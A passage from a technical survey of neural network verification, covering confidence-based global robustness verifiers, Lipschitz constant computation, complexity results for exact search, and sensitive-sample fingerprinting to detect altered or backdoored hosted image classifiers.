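In the example, class 0 has a fixed score of 0.5 and ε = 0.02. The threshold for class 1 is 0.2, which is the confidence at x = 0.47. The threshold for class 0 is also 0.2, because of the input 0.43.

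A weakness in the definition appears when ε rises to 0.05. The most confident input of class 1 that can flip is now x = 0.5. Its confidence, also 0.5, is the highest the network gives to any input, so any threshold that excludes it from the guarantee also excludes every other input, even though no input above x = 0.5 can flip. Confidence cannot separate x = 0.5 from x = 0.9, because f is 1 at both.

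### How VHAGaR finds the threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, encodes the problem as a MILP, looks for relations between the two copies that shrink the search, and runs a gradient search to give the solver a good starting point.

The MILP contains two copies of the network. VHAGaR handles ℓ∞ perturbations, changes in brightness and contrast, black squares, patches of altered pixels, shifts and rotations.

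The relations between the copies come partly from the perturbation. In an example from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, the perturbation blackens one corner pixel of a 16-pixel image. Three of the four units in the first layer do not receive that pixel, so they have the same value in both copies and need one on-or-off variable each instead of two. The fourth unit gives the pixel a positive weight, so blackening it can only lower the unit's value. If the unit is off for the original image, it must also be off for the altered one. Such relations carry over to later layers when the signs of the weights allow it. Otherwise, VHAGaR can solve a small optimisation problem to find which copy of a unit has the larger value.

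For brightness changes, VHAGaR treats increases and decreases separately. In the example network, one half of the search would require x′ ≥ x. Any unit that is on for x is then also on for x′, which leaves five of the seven possible joint patterns. All these relations hold for every allowed pair of inputs, so they speed up the search without changing its result.

The gradient search starts from up to 10,000 inputs, taken from a data set and from random noise, with a wide range of confidences. It adjusts each input and its perturbation together to raise the network's confidence in the original input while moving the perturbed one into another class. The highest confidence among inputs whose perturbed version changes class gives the solver a lower bound to start from. If a unit has the same state, on or off, for more than 95% of the successful inputs, VHAGaR also passes that state to the solver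 as a hint.

In one test on a convolutional network with 540 units, the plain encoding still had a large gap after ten minutes, while VHAGaR found the exact threshold within 72 seconds. In tests on two digit classifiers, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the plain encoding. It was only 1.7 times as fast as a version without the gradient search, so most of the gain came from the relations between the copies.

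### How tight the thresholds are

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VHAGaR with a version of Marabou that they had extended with a binary search over thresholds. They tested both programs on networks with 20 to 2,077 units and gave each program three hours for each pair of an original and a target class. They expressed the thresholds as percentages of the highest confidence the network can give to any input. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

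The second number overstates how much worse Marabou did. The most confident input that flips cannot have a confidence above 100%, but Marabou's average upper bound exceeded 100% for every network and perturbation in the main comparison. Capping those bounds at 100% would reduce its gap considerably. VHAGaR's advantage is still real, because Marabou's upper bounds ruled out nothing.

The next table shows results, averaged over pairs of classes, for a convolutional digit classifier with 550 units. The sampling column gives the highest confidence among the images that flipped in a data set of 70,000.

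| Perturbation | VHAGaR | Marabou | Data set sampling | Time for VHAGaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 3–181% | 12% | 180 min |
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 17–202% | 18% | 166 min |
| Brightness up by at most 0.1 | 15–22% | 5–233% | 4% | 180 min |
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 4–300% | 0% | 0.8 min |
| Black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | 10–195% | 9% | 1.2 min |
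| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 93% | 5–212% | 19% | 3.8 min |
| Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 33–155% | 11% | 1.6 min |

The gap averaged 1.9 but varied widely with the type of perturbation. VHAGaR found nearly exact thresholds for squares, shifts and rotations within minutes, but often ran out of time when every pixel could change independently, probably because such a perturbation gives the solver no fixed relation between the copies to start from.

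Across all the tests, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9.2 times those from sampling a data set and 25.6 times those from random sampling. Sampling was over 100 times as fast. Sampling the data set tried only real images, while VHAGaR could use any image, so the factor of 9.2 doesn't measure only how much sampling missed.

The thresholds also show which mistakes are easy to cause. With a black 5 × 5 square near the centre, the threshold was 13 for turning a "5" into a "0" but only 2 for turning it into a "4", measured in raw score differences. An image that the network classifies as a "5" with a confidence of 8 might therefore become a "0", but never a "4".

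### Later definitions and solvers

In some applications, a person checks every prediction the network is unsure about. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue that a flip to an unsure prediction does little harm in such applications. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident that the image shows a cat. If a person reviews every prediction below 80% confidence, the mistake never takes effect. Their symmetric definition therefore counts a flip only if the network is confident both before and after the change.

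In the example, this halves the threshold for ε = 0.02 from 0.2 to 0.1, because the output can change by at most 0.2 and now has to clear the boundary by the same margin on both sides. For ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.25, so the guarantee covers x = 0.9, which the one-sided definition could not. But the guarantee is weaker, and it is of little use for a controller that has to act on every prediction, even the uncertain ones.

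Athavale and colleagues' program, TwoSafe, describes the two inputs, x and x′, as a shared point plus a small separate deviation for each. For the example with ε = 0.05, the shared point ranges from 0.025 to 0.975, and x and x′ each lie within 0.025 of it. This covers exactly the pairs of inputs between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.05 apart. TwoSafe then passes the ranges of both copies and of their difference through the network. Like the interleaved relaxation, it can prove that a network is robust, but a failed proof does not show that the network isn't robust.

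The TwoSafe paper reports tests on networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer and up to 561 inputs, and contrasts this with the 15 ReLUs that an earlier solver for confidence-based robustness could handle. That solver replaces softmax with straight-line pieces, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) proves how much to raise the confidence threshold to make up for the error. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 units in 2024, but it measures confidence by differences between logits, which is a different condition from a limit on the top probability when there are more than two classes.

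Splitting the interleaved relaxation into cases can also tighten it. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on whether a unit's sum is larger in the first copy or the second, instead of on whether the unit is on or off. If the sum is larger in the first copy, for example, the output difference lies between zero and the difference of the sums, a much smaller set than the one the two straight lines enclose. In their small example, splitting on a unit's state gave a range of −0.15 to 0.15 for the output difference, and splitting on the sign of the difference between its sums narrowed this to −0.067 to 0.15.

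On a set of 817 problems, the program SABRE solved more than methods that split on individual units, and it was faster. It is still not exact, because even when the sign of every difference is known, a ReLU may pass on all, part or none of the difference. The search can therefore run out of splits without reaching an answer.

### Encoding the backward pass

LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis, searches for the steepest slope instead of the largest change within a budget. It needs only one copy of the network because the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a convex region equals its largest gradient norm there. But the solver has to represent the gradient as well as the output, so LipMIP encodes both the forward and backward passes.

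The gradient depends on the input only through the states of the units. In the example it is 10a₁ − 10a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a deeper network, the backward pass multiplies the state a of a unit by a quantity v that itself depends on the states of later units. A MILP does not allow products of variables, but a can only be 0 or 1. If v lies between known limits l and u, four linear inequalities force a new variable w to equal a·v:

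l·a ≤ w ≤ u·a and v − u(1 − a) ≤ w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

The first pair forces w to be 0 when a is 0, and the second forces w to equal v when a is 1. LipMIP repeats this through all the layers and maximises the norm of the resulting gradient (the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations).

In the example, the Lipschitz constant of 10 gives the exact maximum output change for ε = 0.05, but twice the true maximum for ε = 0.2. A two-copy search finds the exact maximum for one budget, while LipMIP computes a single constant that bounds the output change for every budget.

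Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of faster methods on two groups of networks. The first group had three hidden layers of 20 units and told handwritten 1s from 7s. For these, they searched only boxes around random centres, within which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The second group classified artificial data and had ten inputs, each of which they searched over its whole range from 0 to 1. The table gives average times and errors.

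| Method | Type of result | Digits, time | Digits, error | Artificial data, time | Artificial data, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 21 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
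| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

The linear relaxation gave the best upper bound on the small boxes. On the whole range, where far more units can switch, its bound was more than four times the true value, and LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming, gave the best upper bound. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, was too low on the digits and too high on the artificial data, so no fixed correction would make it accurate. LipMIP's running times varied widely, with a standard deviation on the digits of 70 seconds, about as large as the mean.

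Stopping LipMIP early saves little time unless a loose bound is acceptable. In a related test on networks with artificial data, the exact answer took 60 seconds on average. Stopping when the solver's gap fell to 10% still took 51 seconds, and stopping at a gap of 100% took 15 seconds but gave bounds that were 70% too high.

Exact values also let researchers compare training methods without worrying that a difference comes from the estimator. Jordan and Dimakis did this for small networks with two inputs. The Lipschitz constant rose during training, and adding a squared (ℓ2) penalty on large weights raised it further, although people often expect this penalty to make a network smoother. Training on adversarial examples kept it lowest. They also found that estimation errors grew during training, so an inexact method could have misjudged the size of these effects.

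### Whether the worst input means anything

Since a search over all possible images tends to end at noise, critics can object that its result says little about real use.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen reply that restricting the search to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist. They also point out, correctly, that a guarantee for all inputs includes the meaningful ones. A proof that no input above the threshold can flip therefore applies to photographs as well as to noise. But if the search finds an input that does flip, and that input is noise, we still don't know whether any photograph above the threshold can flip.

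A guarantee can be valid and still cover no typical input. For the digit classifier in the VHAGaR table, the most confident real image reaches on average only 30% of the highest possible confidence. The threshold for shifts is 93%, so the guarantee covers no typical digit. Yet no real image with a confidence above 19%, on average, changed class when shifted. The search over all inputs thus makes the network look far more fragile than it was on the data. For a black square in the corner, the threshold is 9%, so the guarantee covers the more confident real images. Across all of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tests, the upper bound on the threshold averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence of any image in the data set, and ranged from 0.02 to 3.1 times.

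A compromise is to limit the search to a smaller region. For their simulated car, Wang and colleagues gave each pixel its own lower and upper limit. This excludes many impossible images but still lets every pixel vary independently, so the region contains plenty of noise. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) tried to go further for networks that classify anomalies from histograms. It looked for upper limits and weighted sums that describe the histograms of each class and guarantee the right classification. It found such constraints for some classes of one type of anomaly, but not for another class of that type or for any class of a second type.

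The objection is much weaker for networks with a few physical inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance take five numbers for the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Most combinations within the permitted ranges describe encounters that could happen, so the worst input is one a pilot might face.

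## Why exact search becomes infeasible as networks grow

An exact search must examine or rule out every activation pattern that could contain a better input, so the number of patterns gives a first estimate of how quickly the work can grow.

### Counting the cases

A network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each has 40 units that can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, conceivable activation patterns. Tjeng and colleagues searched digit classifiers with 4,804 units, which have about 10¹⁴⁴⁶ such patterns.

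If the input has only a few numbers, geometry rules out most of these patterns. With two input numbers, each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line in the plane, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces. Within each piece, the sums entering the second layer are again linear functions of the input plus a constant, so the second layer cuts each piece into at most 211 smaller ones. The network therefore has at most 211² = 44,521 linear regions.

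Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a simpler general bound. Up to a constant factor, the number of regions is at most n^((ℓ−1)d), where ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, n is the largest number of units in a hidden layer and d is the number of values in each input. Here that gives 20⁴ = 160,000. For a 784-pixel image, it gives about 10²⁰⁴⁰, which is useless because the network has only 2⁴⁰ patterns.

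Froese and colleagues also describe an algorithm that lists all the regions. It starts with the whole input space and, at each layer, cuts every region along the boundaries where that layer's units switch, recording the linear function on each piece. Solving one linear program per region then finds the largest output, and the slope of the steepest region is the Lipschitz constant. This is practical for networks with two inputs and a few dozen units, but infeasible for networks that take images.

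A problem with a huge number of cases can still be easy to solve. The set of allowed solutions to a linear program can have exponentially many corners, but solvers find the best one without visiting them all. We need more than a count of cases to show that neural networks allow no such shortcut.

### How a network can encode a logic puzzle

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given a proposed solution. Deciding whether a perturbation can change an input's class is in NP, because we can check a proposed perturbation by running the network. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm. An NP-complete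 problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. One such problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, translates this puzzle into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause above, let p = A, q = B and r = 1 − C. The clause then adds

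⅔·(ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)) − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

to the output.

| Conditions that hold | First three units | Fourth unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3, however many of its conditions hold. With m clauses, the output is m/3 if the assignment satisfies all of them and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. Allowing inputs strictly between 0 and 1 does not raise the maximum output, because Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

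Solving the puzzle now means finding the worst perturbation of one input. If every coordinate of that input is ½, the output is −m/6, and an ℓ∞ budget of ½ lets each coordinate take any value between 0 and 1. The output can fall by at most m/3, and it can rise by m/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that always found the worst perturbation in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. A smaller budget does not make the search easier in general, because larger weights in the first layer can encode the same puzzle within that budget.

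Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove the corresponding result for classifiers, that deciding whether any input within ε of a given one gets a different class is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the units' on-or-off behavior. If every unit passes on its sum unchanged, the problem becomes a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains.

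### Approximate answers can be just as hard

Computing the Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard. Virmaux and Scaman proved this in 2018 for the ℓ2 norm and networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extended the result to the other common norms.

For many purposes an approximate value would be enough. An algorithm has an approximation ratio of 2 if its answer is always within a factor of 2 of the true value. Jordan and Dimakis show that, for the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a ratio of N^(1−c), where N is the length of the network's description and c is any constant above 0. For N = 1,000,000 and c = 0.1, that ratio is about 250,000, although such theorems describe growth and do not apply to any particular N. Their proof translates the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge,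 which is notoriously hard to approximate, into the problem of computing the Lipschitz constant.

The result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems.

For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. The 3-SAT network can illustrate Froese and colleagues' argument. Suppose we subtract m/3 − 1/6 from its output and pass the result through another ReLU. If the puzzle has no solution, the new output is 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the Lipschitz constant there is 0. If it has a solution, the output reaches 1/6 somewhere and the constant is positive. An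 estimate within any factor of the true value must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has any sensitive input or gives the same output everywhere. With two hidden layers, even this decision is NP-hard, so every fast method for bounding the Lipschitz constant must be arbitrarily far off on some networks.

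### Few inputs do not remove the difficulty

The 3-SAT network has one input per variable, so it doesn't show whether the search is also hard for networks with few inputs. For a network with n units and d inputs, listing the regions takes about nᵈ steps, which is polynomial for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm might take 2ᵈ·n² steps. With 1,000 units and five inputs, that would be 32 million steps instead of 10¹⁵. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if it has an algorithm like this, where d can affect a multiplying factor but not the exponent of n.

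Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph, whose nodes are each given one of k colours, contains k nodes of different colours that are all joined to each other. The network they build from the graph has one input per colour, however many nodes the graph has.

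The construction gives each node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work for four nodes. The network gives one point for each input that equals the number of a node of the right colour, and one point for each pair of inputs whose sum equals that of two joined nodes. The points fall to zero a short distance from these values. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if the graph contains the required three nodes, and never exceeds 5 otherwise. The network would still need only three inputs for a graph with 10,000 nodes.

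Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time of exact search grows as the network's size raised to an exponent that must increase at least in proportion to the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues therefore call listing the regions "essentially optimal". But the theorem would still allow an algorithm with an exponent a tenth as large, which would be far faster in practice for five inputs.

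The problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input number if the number of layers is unlimited, because the digits of that number can encode a list of choices that the first layers extract.

Limiting the width helps only in the extreme case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks with one unit per layer can be checked in polynomial time, because their output only rises or only falls and has few straight pieces. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks that repeatedly receive their own output as input, as can happen in a control loop. Approximating the worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard even with four units per layer and a limited number of rounds. If the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can achieve this for every network.

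### Input-convex networks are a partial exception

In an input-convex network, no weight after the first layer is negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. The example network from earlier sections is not input-convex because it has an output weight of −10.

For these networks, one linear program can find the largest value of any chosen entry of the gradient. If the perturbation is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any entry, so two linear programs per input dimension are enough, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. For the ℓ∞ norm, the method of Froese and colleagues needs one linear program for every combination of signs, or 2ᵈ for d input dimensions. This is manageable for ten dimensions, but a 784-pixel image would require about 10²³⁶ linear programs.

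The exception does not extend to the ℓ2 norm. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study networks of the form

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

Each unit that is on adds its weight vector to the gradient, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the weight vectors a₁ to aₙ. Computing it is NP-hard and probably not fixed-parameter tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) extends the fixed-parameter result to every ℓp norm with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity.

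Approximation is easier here than for general networks. For any fixed accuracy, such as within 1%, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that the computation needed for greater accuracy probably has to grow faster as the number of inputs rises.

### "Some input" and "every tampering"

Searching for an input and a perturbation together takes solvers much longer than searching for a perturbation alone, but both problems are in NP. We can check a proposed input and perturbation by running the network twice. Finding an input that reveals a known change to the weights is also in NP, because we can check a proposed input by running the original and changed networks on it.

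Suppose we want an input whose output changes under every tampering in a large set. Checking a proposed input then requires searching for a tampering that leaves the output unchanged. Problems of the form "is there some A that works for every B?", where each pair of A and B is quick to check, make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. This class contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. If they are right, even a program that solved every NP problem instantly would not make the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ easy.

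*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies many questions about networks in this way. The table combines some of its results with those of Marro and Lombardi.

| Question | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can a perturbation change the class of this input? | some δ | NP-complete |
| Do two given networks differ on any input? | some x | NP-complete |
| Can a trigger force one class on all inputs? | some trigger, every x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
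| Can any weights make the network robust at this input? | some W, every δ | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can a weight change within the tolerance cause an unsafe output? | some Δ, some x | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Does any input react to every tampering in a set? | some x, every Δ | not classified |

The result for triggers assumes that each trigger pixel has a finite list of possible values. The result implies that a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier cannot settle the question for every network, unless complexity classes that theorists believe are different are in fact equal.

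The difficulty of the last question depends on the set of tamperings. If the set is a short list, the question remains in NP, because we can check a proposed input by running every version of the network on it. If the set contains every possible change, the answer is usually no. In the example network, changes to the two output weights can cancel out at x = 1, and at every other input some change similarly leaves the output the same. If only the output weights of a network with one output can change, and linear inequalities describe the allowed changes, a linear program can check a proposed input. When hidden weights can change too, the form of the question suggests that it is harder than NP but does not prove it.

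When only the input is unknown, each unit multiplies unknown values by constants. Making the weights unknown too adds a different kind of difficulty, because the network then multiplies unknowns by each other, and several layers can build up complicated polynomials. The class ∃ℝ consists of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is probably larger.

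Wurm proves that the question about unsafe outputs is ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged and the tolerances are very small. A MILP of polynomial size therefore cannot express the question in general, unless ∃ℝ = NP. The proof requires the network to share weights between two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open whether the result holds without shared weights.

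### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, so they would still be true if exact search were fast on every network anyone has trained.

Searching around one input of a trained network is often much easier than one would expect from the counts. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the region bound is about 10⁵¹, but the best programs solve each competition problem in under two minutes. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, the undecided units allow about 10³⁶ patterns for an average image, but the solver needed only a few seconds.

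Heuristic search can also come much closer to the optimum than the theorems guarantee. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, Marro and Lombardi compared the best result of seven attacks with the exact distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The best result overestimated this distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

Results for searches over all inputs are less encouraging. In Wang and colleagues' tests on fuel consumption, doubling the number of hidden units from 8 to 16 multiplied the exact MILP's time by 8, doubling it to 32 multiplied the time by about 90, and doubling it to 64 multiplied the time by more than 1,100. If the time were proportional to a fixed power of the number of units, these factors would all be the same, so exponential growth fits the results better, though they cover only four networks.

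Soltanalian shows that exact search can remain hard even when a network's weights and biases are slightly randomized. The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a full solution from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. For a puzzle with m clauses, the corresponding network's largest output is m/3 if the puzzle has a full solution and at most 0.3m otherwise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias shifts the output by an amount that grows with m, but this shift is almost always too small to close the gap. With 64 clauses, the noise changes the right answer with a probability of at most 0.03%. Soltanalian points out that the theorem can't be used to predict how long a verifier will take on trained networks.

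Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᴾ helps explain why new attacks keep defeating defences. An attacker has to find some perturbation that does damage, which is an NP problem, while a defender has to find some weights that withstand every perturbation, which is a Σ₂ᴾ problem. This explanation is plausible, but their proof uses networks built to compute logical formulas, and they acknowledge that attackers have other advantages, such as being able to concentrate on one input while a defender has to protect many.

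Developers can also train a network in ways that make exact search easier. Tjeng and colleagues' solver was almost 40 times as fast on a network trained with a proven bound as on one trained on gradient attacks. This does not help someone who has to check a finished network from a supplier they do not trust. A hostile supplier could choose a hard puzzle whose solution only they know, and make the network misbehave only on inputs that encode a solution. An exact solver would have to solve the puzzle to find such an input.

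## Sensitive samples that reveal changed weights

Companies often train their own networks but rent a cloud provider's computers to run them. The owner keeps a copy known to be unaltered, but can check the hosted version only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. An intruder may have planted a backdoor in the hosted version or retrained it to misread stop signs, or the provider may have compressed it to save storage. Asking the provider for a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, does not help, because a dishonest provider can report the original's hash while running an altered network.

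The owner can instead run a few inputs through the trusted copy, send the same inputs to the provider and compare the outputs. Ordinary inputs make poor tests because an attacker trains a backdoored network to answer them correctly, and good compression hardly changes the answers. A sensitive sample is an input the owner chooses because the network's output for it changes noticeably when the weights change.

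### A score for unknown weight changes

The owner does not know how the weights might have changed. He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look for inputs that react to small changes of any kind. For output number i, the first-order approximation is

fᵢ(x; W + Δ) ≈ fᵢ(x; W) + gᵢ · Δ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The squared output change is then about (gᵢ · Δ)². Suppose that each weight changes independently, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Multiplying out the square gives one term per weight and one per pair of weights. The pair terms average to zero, so

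average of (gᵢ · Δ)² = σ²·‖gᵢ‖².

Summing over the outputs gives σ²·S(x), where S(x) is the squared weight gradient summed over the outputs. The owner can rank inputs by S(x) without knowing σ, because σ scales every score equally. The ranking holds on average but may fail for a particular weight change.

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the two output weights of the example network typically changes the output by 0.1 × √0.61 = 0.078 at x = 1, but by only 0.005 at x = 0.45.

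He and colleagues compute the score only for the weights of the last layer. If the network outputs softmax probabilities, the score then splits into two factors:

S(x) = ‖J‖² · (‖h‖² + 1).

Here h is the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer, J is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the logits, ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm, and the 1 comes from the biases. The first factor is 0.25 when two classes have probability 50% each, and close to zero when the network is nearly certain. High-scoring images therefore tend to lie near a decision boundary and to activate the last hidden layer strongly. If the network outputs raw logits, the first factor is constant, so the score depends only on the activations.

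### The gradient search

The owner runs projected gradient ascent on the trusted copy to maximize S. The search starts from a natural image and stops once the image differs from the original by more than a set amount, or after 1,000 rounds. The owner then stores the final image and the trusted copy's output for it.

Each step takes more computation than a step towards an adversarial example, because S contains gradients and the search must differentiate them again. He and colleagues took 3.2 seconds on average to generate one sample. Without a limit on the distance from the original image, the score rises until it levels off, but visible artefacts appear in the image.

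Sensitive samples can look like adversarial examples, and similar searches find both. An adversarial example is used to compare one network's outputs on two inputs, while a sensitive sample is used to compare two networks' outputs on the same input. An adversarial example has to produce a wrong answer, but the trusted copy's answer to a sensitive sample can be right or wrong, as long as the owner knows that answer and it changes when the weights do.

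The distance between the two kinds of input depends on what the provider returns. If it returns full outputs, the best sensitive sample can lie in a flat region, as x = 1 does in the example. If it returns only labels, a weight change is visible only if it moves a decision boundary past the input, so good samples lie near a boundary and are highly sensitive to input changes too. Such samples are harder to find than adversarial examples because, as *iNNformant* (2021) explains, an adversarial example can lie anywhere beyond the boundary, while an input that distinguishes two versions of a network has to lie between their boundaries. In the example, raising the first output weight from 10 to 11 moves the boundary from 0.45 to about 0.4455, so only inputs between those two values change class.

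### Weights that a sample cannot test

If a ReLU unit is off for an input, it outputs 0. The next layer multiplies this 0 by the unit's outgoing weights, so changing those weights doesn't affect the network's output for that input. In the example, the second unit is off at x = 0.45, so its outgoing weight could change from −10 to 1,000 without affecting f(0.45).

The weights and bias that feed the unit are invisible too, but only until a change is large enough to switch the unit on.

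One sample therefore leaves many weights untested. He and colleagues generate a few hundred samples and pick a small set that together switch on as many units as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they choose greedily, each time adding the sample that switches on the most units not yet covered. This method provably covers at least 63% as many units as the best set of the same size.

Coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied it to networks by counting the neurons that a set of test inputs activates. It reported that some neurons in fully connected layers, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, are very hard to activate. He and colleagues could not achieve full coverage either. In one example with a face recogniser, ten selected samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 units,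 or 80.5%. The weights leading out of the other 800 units could change by any amount without affecting any of the ten outputs.

Even full coverage would not guarantee detection. At x = 1 both units of the example network are on, yet the earlier change of the output weights to 10.5 and −10.6 cancels out there. Adding x = 0.45 as a second sample reveals the change, because only the first unit is on there and any change to its output weight changes the output. In general, a change to the weights behind a given logit goes undetected if it satisfies one linear equation per sample. With 4,096 such weights and ten samples, some changes always satisfy all ten equations. An attacker who does not know the samples is unlikely to make such a change by accident, so the method can still work well in practice.

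### How many samples are enough

He and colleagues count a check as successful if the altered network gives at least one sample a different top label. The table gives the share of checks that missed the change.

| Change to the network | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
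| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Image classifier stored at lower precision | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

The rates are averages over 10,000 repetitions, but the paper describes only one altered network for each attack. They therefore show how often a set of samples fails to detect that network, not what share of all backdoored networks would escape detection. The 0.04% for compression may also be too low, because in a second calculation in the same paper, it takes 18 samples to reduce the miss rate to 0.1%.

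In these tests, the owner needs three sensitive samples, compared with 309 ordinary images, to miss the change from stop sign to speed limit no more than once in 100 million checks. The check is easier still when a service returns more than a label. When the face recogniser returned its three highest-ranked labels, a single sample detected the backdoor practically every time.

In another test in the 2018 paper, which did not depend on any known attack, He and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to some of the weights of a single-layer face recogniser. When the noise affected 1% of the weights, the samples detected over 95% of the changes. A single-layer network is an easy case, though, because it has no hidden units that could be off.

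### The same task for a constraint solver

In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl, Pearce and Fei use Z3, a general SMT solver, to find any input that is sensitive enough. Their smallest network classifies 14 × 14 pixel greyscale images as speed limit signs or stop signs. It has three hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 ReLU units and a single output, the logit for "stop". They assume that an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the network classify signs with a trigger as stop signs.

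Such an attack typically raises a few weights to produce the wrong answer and lowers others to keep the network accurate when the trigger is absent. Docena and colleagues assume that the largest 30% of the output weights rise by 0.05 to 0.25, that the rest stay the same or fall, and that the hidden layers do not change. The changes to the output weights then multiply the same hidden activations as before, so the logit changes by

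δ · h = δ₁h₁ + δ₂h₂ + …,

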